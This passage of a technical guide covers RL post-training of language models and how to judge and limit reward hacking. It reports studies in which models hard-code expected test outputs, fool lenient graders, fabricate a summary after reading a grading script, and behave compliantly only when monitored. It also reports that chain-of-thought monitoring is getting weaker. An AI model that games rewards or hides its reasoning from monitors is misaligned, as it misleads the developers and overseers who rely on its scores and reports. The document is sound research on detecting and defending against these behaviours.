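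Reward models and rubrics rarely give eight answers exactly the same score, so almost every group produces an update, but that update may reflect only noise. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.71, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had succeeded. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in score produce small advantages. Reward hacking is also possible with all three kinds of reward.

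RL's advantage is clearest in agent tasks, where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. A coding agent might read files, edit a program and run it dozens of times before hidden tests pass or fail. Preference pairs collected in advance cover only the situations that earlier attempts reached. A teacher's token-by-token scores measure how closely the output matches what the teacher would have written, not whether the edit worked, and they tend to become less reliable late in a long rollout. Testing the finished program avoids both problems.

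Rewards can also apply to single steps. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), the model samples several versions of the next step from the same point in a task, and GRPO compares their verified rewards. Uninformative groups waste more compute when attempts are long. *Selective Rollout* (2026) proposes stopping a group partway when its rewards seem likely to end up equal. On a research task with graded rewards, Koyluoglu's curriculum matched the final score of random selection using 45 per cent of the rollouts.

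### Five changes that took GRPO from 30 to 50

Small details of an RL program can decide whether it works. The DAPO team applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, well short of the 47 that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. Five changes raised the score to 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
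| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

The first change stopped the reward from counting unfinished answers as wrong, which had penalised sound reasoning for its length. The fourth changed how GRPO weights the tokens in long answers. Ordinary GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a wrong 600-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 60-token answer. Long, repetitive answers therefore lose little probability per token. The individual gains depend on the order in which the team added the changes, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the total gain is large.

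### When answers lose their variety

RL can make a model's answers nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with fewer mixed groups. Researchers track this by measuring entropy, or how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06.

PPO's clipping contributes to the loss of entropy. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. DAPO's second change raised the upper ε to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, which increased entropy and added two points on AIME.

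Continued training on problems the model already solves probably also reduces the variety of its solutions. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the model learns little from these updates, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions it samples most often. Dropping solved problems from the training prompts should therefore help preserve variety as well as save computation.

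Rewarding entropy directly is a less dependable remedy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus doesn't prevent the loss of variety, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) warns that such bonuses can destabilise training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that entropy falls under GRPO because token-level updates that lower it consistently outweigh those that raise it. Rescaling the two kinds of update to balance them improved stability and final scores on six mathematics tests.

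But more entropy isn't always better. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs whose rewards collapsed and found that entropy rose sharply at the same time in every one. They estimated how each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates that would raise it most. This kept training stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, all four runs collapsed earlier than with no filter, one of them after about 250 steps instead of 500.

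These results show two different failures. In one, entropy gradually falls and progress stalls, while in the other, entropy jumps and the reward collapses. YSS and colleagues chose settings that were already prone to collapse and made four updates from each batch, so their filter may not suit a run whose entropy is falling. A team should watch for both rises and falls in entropy and choose a remedy that fits the one it sees.

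### When rollouts go stale

Answers vary in length, so a program that waits for the slowest one leaves processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model while other machines are still generating, but the rollouts then come from an older version of the model. Agent tasks make this worse because, as Marek and Ryabinin note, some attempts finish in minutes while others take hours or days.

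Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness GRPO tolerates. They varied the learning rate η and the number of updates s between refreshes of the generating model. Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave the same pattern, and further runs with the larger model narrowed the limit at s = 32:

| Updates between refreshes (s) | Highest stable learning rate | Lowest learning rate that collapsed |
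|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Stability depended roughly on the product of the interval s and the learning rate η, so a team that doubles the interval should halve the learning rate. Among unstable runs, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, so a short trial can make an unstable setting look safe. At s = 32, the reward collapsed after 32 updates with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 with 10⁻⁷, while a run at 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ was still stable after about 1,400.

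The exact limits don't carry over to other programs. The DAPO team made 16 updates per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The product of those two numbers is five times the level at which the Llama models collapsed, yet the run reached 50 on AIME. Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without correcting for staleness, and mostly ran each setting once.

Corrections can recover most of the accuracy lost to stale rollouts. *GAC* (2026) tested a method that controls how closely successive gradients align. With this method and rollouts 16 steps old, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7 per cent on reasoning tests, compared with 53.8 for fresh rollouts. Other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. A simpler option is to discard rollouts beyond a certain age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that accepting older rollouts slows early learning, and that rollouts age both during generation and while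 they wait for the trainer. Shortening that wait can therefore help even if generation stays slow.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most teams generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even when both programs use the same weights, the rollouts can be off-policy because the programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Such differences usually change token probabilities slightly, but occasionally by a lot. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, are especially sensitive because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks they use.

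*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of this mismatch with a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. The validation reward of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with a standard sampler, but rose to 0.534 with the exact one. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO also collapsed with the standard sampler and stayed stable with the exact one. In one run, the usual measures of KL divergence stayed almost flat while the reward fell, so they are a poor early warning.

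Marek and Ryabinin explain how small differences between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities build up. When the probabilities don't match, the random pushes described earlier no longer cancel on average, and they pull the trainer towards the sampler's errors. The sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, and the cycle repeats. Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which calculates this average push and subtracts it. In models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters with a deliberately less precise sampler, it matched or beat the usual corrections, and its advantage grew with the mismatch. But when the mismatch was mild, training without any correction worked just as well over 800 steps.

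The usual corrections weight each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. A few tokens get enormous weights, so most methods limit them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared several remedies on three mixture-of-experts models. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and three runs:

| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
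|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Weights capped at a fixed value (TIS) | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with extreme weights ignored (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Weighting by whole answer (GSPO) | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| More precise 16-bit format (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that tightens for confident tokens (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

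CIS, the researchers' own method, came first on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was less than a point and often within the variation between runs. GSPO came second on one model and last on another, so a remedy that works for one model may not work for another. Combining remedies may work better. In the experiments with the exact sampler, capping token weights and rejecting rollouts with a large total mismatch came close to matching the run without mismatch.

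*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly grow longer, which often happens shortly before a collapse. This needs no change to either program. A team can also measure the mismatch directly by recording the probabilities that both programs give to the same tokens. If large disagreements are rare, the team can start without a correction and add one if they become more common.

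## Judging the risk of reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is harder to notice than a collapsed run, which shows up in the training log as a falling reward. When a policy hacks its reward, the reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. The risk depends mostly on how the reward can be wrong and how far training optimizes the policy for that reward, so a team can partly judge the risk before a run starts.

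### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

RL trains a model to increase a numerical reward, which is only a proxy for the good answers developers want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compression, because a reward combines many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may therefore get the same score, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

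Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish two effects, the milder of which is noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error with equal variance. High scores then come partly from luck, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. True quality still rises with the score, but only half as much.

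Reward hacking starts to do actual harm when the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may give higher scores to any longer answer. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to explain most of the decline they measured.

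### The overoptimisation law

Measuring that decline with human raters would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues simulated the raters. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with PPO against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell, following

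$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy π_init, and d measures how far the policy has moved from it. The constant a reflects how much the policy gains at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d^{*}=e^{\,a/b-1},\qquad R(d^{*})=b\,d^{*}$$

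With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at d ≈ 4.5:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Whatever the values of a and b, the policy loses its entire gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond that point, it is worse than it was before training.

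Larger proxy reward models had nearly the same a but a smaller b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best true reward from 1.79 to 3.09. More preference data also helped, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a team can't use their results to work out how many labels it needs.

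A team also can't use the law to decide in advance when to stop training, because estimating a and b requires measurements of true reward, and the constants change with the reward model. Real raters may also prefer answers that only look good, a source of error that the simulation leaves out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, so the curve isn't specific to RL.

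### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, the obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the law predicts that four rounds could reach four times the peak reward, at four times the distance. This forecast is optimistic, and Gao and colleagues warned that such gains could continue only up to some number of rounds.

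Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. The proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

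The best reward models learned from the preference data of all rounds, not just the latest. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their flawed behaviour and did not recover after overoptimising again in the second round. These models were small by current standards, but following the advice adds little work beyond longer reward-model training.

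### Verifiers can be gamed too

A program that checks answers can accept wrong ones, even though it isn't biased toward long or flattering ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines a verifier that never rejects a correct answer but accepts some wrong ones. The paper counts a run as reward hacking when the share of accepted answers rises while the share of correct ones falls. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the verifier reliably accepts certain wrong answers, the policy can learn to write more of them.

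A verifier that wrongly accepts answers is more dangerous than one that wrongly rejects them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions that followed programmed rules, so the researchers could check both the decision and the reason exactly. They then introduced faults into the verifier one at a time. As the verifier's error increased, damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the fault made it too lenient as when it made it too strict.

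Lenient graders are common in tasks for agents. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which a model operates a terminal. The auditors asked three leading models to cheat but didn't show them the grading code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 per cent, and on 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. These figures measure how many graders models can fool, not how often they try. But RL reinforces any exploit the policy finds, so a weak grader is a risk even if the model wouldn't normally look for exploits.

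Rubric scores are only as reliable as the language model that checks the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

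| Grader | Agreement with the panel | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76–83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak grader, most of the model's apparent improvement late in training was therefore false. A third of the grading errors, the largest group, involved criteria with several parts. For example, the grader might give full credit for naming a drug when the criterion required both the drug and its dose. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

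Even an accurate grader can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't list. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more points, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### How SmolLM3's brief mode learned to reason at length

Hugging Face met a milder form of the problem when it applied GRPO to SmolLM3. The model's median answer to competition problems was about 2,000 tokens long in its brief mode and 16,000 in its long-reasoning mode. The team trained only the brief mode, using mathematics problems with known answers. Reward and accuracy both rose, but the answers became much longer. The model had begun to reason at length in brief mode without being prompted to, writing "Wait" and rechecking its calculations as it does in long-reasoning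 mode.

The team calls this reward hacking, although the verifier made no mistakes and the answers were correct more often. The reward measured only correctness, but the brief mode was also supposed to keep answers short. An accurate reward can therefore still push a model away from what its developers want.

Hugging Face contained the problem with the gradual length penalty from DAPO. Let |y| be the length of an answer in tokens, L_max the length at which the penalty reaches its maximum, and L_cache the width of the zone in which it grows:

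$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[8pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

Suppose L_max is 3,000 and L_cache is 500, so the penalty starts at 2,500 tokens. An answer of 2,800 tokens gets a penalty of (2,500 − 2,800)/500 = −0.6. If a correct answer earns 1, the total reward for a correct answer of this length is 0.4. A correct answer of more than 3,000 tokens earns a total of 0, the same as a short wrong answer. In a group with several correct solutions, GRPO therefore favors those that stay under the limit.

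The team tried penalties from 1,500 to 4,000 tokens. Those between 2,000 and 4,000 greatly improved the score on AIME 2025 while limiting answer length, and 2,500 to 3,000 gave the best balance. The penalty also lowered the average reward during training, so the run with the highest reward did not produce the most useful model.

### Habits that outlast training

Exploits learned in training can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which they gave a model knowledge of possible exploits, then let it learn to use them on coding tasks from the company's own production RL. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that a model that has learned to exploit rewards in one area can go on to more strategic misconduct, such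 as appearing to comply when monitored and pursuing other aims when unobserved. The Anthropic study shows that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training leads to such misconduct, because the researchers supplied the exploits.

Beigi and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they trained a model to game coding tests, its sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong) rose by 22.5 per cent, although the reward did not encourage it.

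Released models also exploit flawed tasks more often after RL. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings where a model can score well by improper means. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The paper compares four pairs of open models from before and after reasoning training. The rate of exploits rose by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms, where a rise of 170 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

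Some of that increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater inclination, because the pre-RL models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have the chance. The pair of models with the smallest increase isn't a clean test of RL, because the later model had also been trained with DPO and the earlier one had already been trained on the written reasoning of RL-trained models.

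Reward hacking rates also vary too much between tasks for a team to rely on published averages. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

### Whether larger models hack more

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that size had little effect. With the weak medical grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

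Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models hacked less. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text, to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about a picture. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusal. Another also compared keywords with a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for details from the image. A much larger model then judged what share of the outputs were hacks:

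| Parameters | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, though most of the improvement came below 8 billion parameters. A better reward could reduce hacking as much as a larger model did. The 4-billion-parameter model with the second reward hacked less than the 32-billion-parameter model with the first. Under the first reward, the judge rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers below the model's own answers from before RL.

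Tests of coding agents found a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones. Weak and strong models did about equally well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on them than on the visible ones. However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, ending with a higher measured reward and a lower true one. Canale notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family.

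These results may differ because a stronger model can earn more reward by doing the real task instead of cheating, but it can also find exploits that a weaker model would miss. Size may make little difference when every model can easily find the exploit, such as giving vague answers to a lenient grader. The Playbook recommends RL mainly for models with at least 20 billion parameters, but nothing here suggests that a model of that size is safe from reward hacking.

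### How well the defences work

Beigi and colleagues tested several defences under the same conditions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Gamed code means solutions that exploit the visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on hidden tests:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gamed code | Hidden tests passed |
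|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RL without a defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model trained to ignore irrelevant features (InfoRM) | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
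| Auditor that reduces suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Real ability and cheating rose together during RL without a defence against reward hacking. A better score on hidden tests therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, so a team should also check how the model reaches its solutions.

A KL penalty reduces hacking by limiting how far the policy can move, which also prevents some useful learning. In the table, it cut sycophancy by 14 points and helpfulness by 9. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they cautioned that this result may depend on their settings. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out hacking, because a targeted change can alter behaviour sharply without moving the policy far.

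Early stopping works only if the team has a signal other than the training reward. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint. But with the weak medical grader, the model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

**Held-out graders.** A separate panel of graders can supply the missing signal, as long as its scores never enter the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel was expensive because it needed three calls to leading models for every criterion, so they also tested a cheaper measure. The policy writes answers given the rubric, and the researchers compute how much less likely the same answers would be without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. The measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's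 reward, and its best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's. The evidence comes from four runs with one 7-billion-parameter model, so a team should check the measure against a stronger grader before relying on it.

**Ensembles.** Averaging several reward models cancels errors that differ between them, but not those they share. The ensemble in the table helped about as much as the KL penalty, or slightly more. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest one. Ensembles of larger reward models did better and nearly matched a single model trained on all the data.

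Correcting the reward addresses the cause of hacking and can reduce it substantially. A stronger grader cut wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh of the level with a weaker one, and checking the answer as well as its form reduced hacking by 40 per cent in Yao and colleagues' smallest model. But adding an unreliable check can increase hacking. Their keyword check for image details did so at every model size, because a model could pass it by mentioning objects without looking at them properly. In a related task with charts, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent when a language model that could see the image did the checking.

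A team can look for weaknesses in the verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing it directly, much as software testers feed a program unusual inputs to find bugs. This can reveal, for example, that the verifier runs only the visible tests or treats a printed message as proof of success. Because one repair is rarely enough, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* calls for a new search after each one. It also investigates whether a weaker model can find and repair weaknesses well enough to protect the verifier against a stronger model.

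**Auditing during training.** The auditor in the last row of the table is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues train it against a second policy that searches for exploits. During the actual training run, the auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, and the program multiplies the reward by a power of that estimate. With a power of 1, an answer with a reward of 2 and an estimate of 0.1 earns 0.2. The method gave the best results on all three models tested, but the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method's designers ran the comparison.

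Yao and colleagues also compared RL algorithms under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. GRPO's hacking rate was 48 to 53 per cent and RLOO's was 67 to 68 per cent, while DAPO's fell from 67 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 46 per cent at 8 billion. GRPO learned most slowly in the 2-billion-parameter runs, so its lower hacking rate may be partly because it had made less progress towards the phrase.

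Reading a model's reasoning can reveal reward hacking, because some models write down what they are doing. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked to summarise an article, but the file was empty. It read the grading script, saw that only the format counted, and made up a summary. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch this hack, which the grader could not detect.

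This safeguard is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Suspicious reasoning is still good evidence of a hack, but finding none does little to show that a run is clean.

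## Judging the same risk in online DPO and distillation

Online DPO and OPD are also open to reward hacking, although the Playbook's table includes a warning about reward design only for RL. Online DPO learns from a judge's choices and OPD from a teacher's scores, and either can be wrong. OPD also carries the risk that a student that copies its teacher well will pick up the teacher's faults.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

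Something like reward hacking can occur in ordinary DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned to summarize posts by training on a fixed dataset of preferences, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose, peaked and fell, as true reward does in RL.

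With a low β, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO deteriorated less than DPO, probably because it trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers rather than an ever wider one.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of training pairs ranked correctly was a good predictor of the win rate. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rate, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

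The cause is partly different from that in RL. A preference dataset covers a tiny share of all possible answers, and the DPO loss can fall while probability moves to the rest. Even a policy with the lowest possible loss can be very bad. Suppose the shirt problem has three possible answers. Two reach 33 dollars, one by subtracting and one by multiplying, and the third is 16.50. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One label marks subtraction as better and another marks multiplication as better, so the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both correct answers have the same log-ratio. The unchanged reference model meets this condition, but so does a policy that gives the correct answers 0.05 each and 16.50 a probability of 0.9.

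The loss doesn't rule out the bad policy, though training won't necessarily reach it. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### What fresh labels fix and what they expose

Online DPO largely closes this gap, because such answers soon reach the judge, and a sound judge rejects them. But fresh labels also let the policy learn to exploit the judge's flaws. As the policy produces more of whatever the judge overrates, the judge's bias affects a growing share of the pairs, whereas in a fixed dataset that share stays the same.

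Suppose a judge always prefers an answer that ends with "I have checked this result", whether or not the claim is true. If a share q of the policy's answers end this way, the chance that exactly one of two answers does is 2q(1 − q). At q = 2 per cent, the phrase determines the preferred answer in 3.9 per cent of pairs, and in a fixed dataset that share would not change. If online training raises q to 20 per cent, the share rises to 32 per cent, and at q = 50 per cent it reaches half. Picking the best of eight answers makes the phrase spread faster, since about 15 per cent of the preferred answers would contain it even at q = 2 per cent.

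Sun and colleagues at Nvidia measured both effects. They treated a reward model with 340 billion parameters as the true judge and trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to please it. Their online method, RPO, is a relative of DPO that also uses the size of the difference in reward. In some runs they withheld the true judge during training and used a reward model trained on its preferences instead. The true judge then compared each model with the SFT model it started from:

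| Training | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO with the true judge's labels | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Offline RPO with the true judge's scores | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Online RPO with the true judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Online RPO with the learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |

Fresh answers helped when the true judge scored them. When the learned reward model scored them instead, most of the gain disappeared, and the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Offline DPO, trained on the same preferences, did much better. A team with a fixed set of human labels and no reliable judge may therefore do better with offline DPO than with an online method.

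The results with the true judge look better than a real project could expect, because the same model supplied the training signal and graded the outcome. Outputs that exploited the judge's flaws therefore also earned high grades.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the training in rounds, with the 70-billion-parameter model and the true judge. Before each offline round, the current policy generated new answers and the judge scored them. Both versions kept improving, and after three rounds the online model won 93.8 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model. It generally stayed ahead, but its lead shrank with each round. They recommend online rounds when a strong reward model or verifier is available, and offline rounds with new labels when people do the labelling. Working in rounds also gives a team time to inspect a sample of labels before the policy learns from them.

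### Whether a cautious start protects a later online run

Some teams run ordinary DPO first and continue online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a higher β in the first stage led to more reward hacking later, even though it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then ran RL against the average of three small reward models. They measured damage by how far the reward outgrew accuracy on school mathematics, added up over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively.

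This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from one model and three values of β, and the penalty for drifting during the RL stage also rose with β, so the starting policy wasn't the only difference. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of entropy in the cautious policies, but entropy was almost the same in all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. Their proof also implies that a higher β should raise entropy.

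The measure of damage is also fragile because it divides the reward by its starting value. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between reward and accuracy reached about minus three million, probably because the starting value was close to zero. The total counts only positive gaps, so it excludes this one. The study gives reason not to rely on a high β as protection, but it doesn't justify choosing a low one, which led to early overoptimisation in the summarization experiments.

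### In what sense distillation is "unhackable"

Thinking Machines says that reverse KL, unlike most reward models, is "unhackable" in the sense that a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view.

The claim holds in that sense. At each position in an answer, the student's expected score is the negative of its KL divergence from the teacher. That score can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. A policy trained on a reward model may find a bad answer that scores higher than any good one, whereas the student gets its highest expected score by matching the teacher exactly.

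But the teacher may be wrong, and a real run stops well before the student fully agrees with it. Most programs also score each token without considering its effect on later tokens, so the student may be penalized for starting to repeat itself but hardly at all for continuing. Once an answer has stated twenty times that the price is 30 dollars, both models give a high probability to repeating it. If both give the next token a probability of 0.99, its score is 0.

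Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a run that ended this way. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, and answers could have up to 8,192 tokens. On three years of AIME problems, the models compared as follows:

| | Teacher | Student before OPD | Student after OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,090 | 1,180 | 8,160 |
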